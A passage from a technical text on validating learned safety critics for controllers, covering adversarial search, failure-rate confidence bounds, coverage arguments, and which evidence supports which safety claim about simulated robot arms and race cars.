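The shortcut formula understates the limits on the failure rate. For a barrier with one adjustable parameter and no failed runs, it gives a failure rate of zero, which no finite number of runs can establish, while the exact sum gives the 0.7%. The guarantee also assumes that every permitted starting state is safe and that the runs in training resemble those in use.

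### Searching for failures on purpose

In random testing, most runs start from easy states. An *adversarial search* simulates a run, changes the starting state to lower the safety margin, and repeats this until a run fails. A single failure refutes the claim that a critic is sound.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. It follows the slope of the margin, so it can miss a narrow dangerous region surrounded by states with comfortable margins, where no slope leads to the danger. The toy car's critic with a single wrong label is an example. The zero-failure bound does not apply either, because the search chose the starting states instead of drawing them independently from a fixed distribution. Ten thousand failed attempts to break a controller therefore do not set an upper limit on its failure rate.

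A search that finds nothing can be misleading. Yang and colleagues needed 15 attempts to verify a robot arm, and their search had found nothing before each of the 14 failed proofs.

Liu and colleagues compared random and adversarial sampling on simulated robot arms, measuring how well the samples covered the states the arm could reach. By their fitted curves, halving the error with random samples takes about 12 times as many runs with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. With adversarial samples, the factors are 7 and 23. The advantage of adversarial sampling grew with dimension over this range, so it was more than the improvement in constants they describe, but the number of runs needed still rose steeply. Their theorem on unavoidable growth applies only to independent samples, so it does not establish how well an adaptive search could do.

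A search that finds no failures provides a guarantee only when combined with a *coverage argument*, a reason why nothing worse can happen between the tested states. This argument can rest on a Lipschitz constant or on monotonicity. Without either, it is sensible to search first, repair what the search finds, and then measure the failure rate on random runs that played no part in the repairs.

### Matching claims to evidence

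Papers on safety critics make four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What a paper must show | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The critic is sound | A proof about the trained network that covers every state in a stated region | A theorem about the equation, zero training error, or any number of clean runs |
| The closed loop is safe in the model | A proof that the controller and filter together avoid failure, with the starts, duration and disturbances stated | A critic that is accurate on average, or a filter whose fallback nobody has checked |
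| The failure rate is below ε | The number of independent runs and failures, the confidence, the distribution of starts and the length of a run | Runs that also served for tuning, or starts chosen by a search |
| The machine is safe | A proof in the model plus justified limits on model, sensor and timing errors, under stated operating conditions | Demonstrations, or results from a simulator alone |

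For a physical machine, engineers often have to settle for a failure rate measured on the machine itself. Training the critic repeatedly does not replace running the machine repeatedly. Even if all five seeds of the pendulum experiment had produced a safe critic, up to 45% of further training runs could produce an unsafe one, at 95% confidence.

The largest system that Feng, Qiu and Bansal tested has 40 state variables, one for a "publisher" and 39 for its "subscribers". They report a verified safe set that fills 97.14% of the state space, and they give the details needed to support a bounded failure rate: the permitted failure rate (0.1%), the confidence (β = 10^-16), the even spread of starting states and the one-second horizon. This evidence supports the claim that, in the simulator, at most one in a thousand accepted starting states leads to failure within a second.

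It does not make the critic sound, and a later test showed that a network with a low error rate can still get the shape of the safe set wrong. Lee and colleagues trained the same method on the same system, for which they could calculate the true boundary of the safe set. They tested a million random states, and only 0.25% of those the network marked safe led to failure, the lowest rate among the four methods compared. They then examined the boundary on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. The network's boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 slices and no curves on nine. Their own method, Contract2Reach, had a higher error rate of 3.04% but produced the wrong number of curves on only 27 slices.

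Testing at random states missed these errors because the slices fill a negligible share of a 40-dimensional space. On each slice, many subscribers have exactly the same value. Random sampling almost never produces such states, but a real system might well start in one.

The one-second horizon is also too short to support a claim about long operation. A system with an independent 0.1% chance of failure each second would have a 97% chance of failing within an hour. Feng, Qiu and Bansal ran a longer test on the seven-variable race car. Without a filter, the car left the track in all 30 runs, after 36 metres on average. With a filter based on the learned value, it completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision. If the starts were independent, 30 runs without a collision imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 10% per run. The car was simulated, so a similar claim about a physical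 car would require separate runs. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 such runs without a crash.
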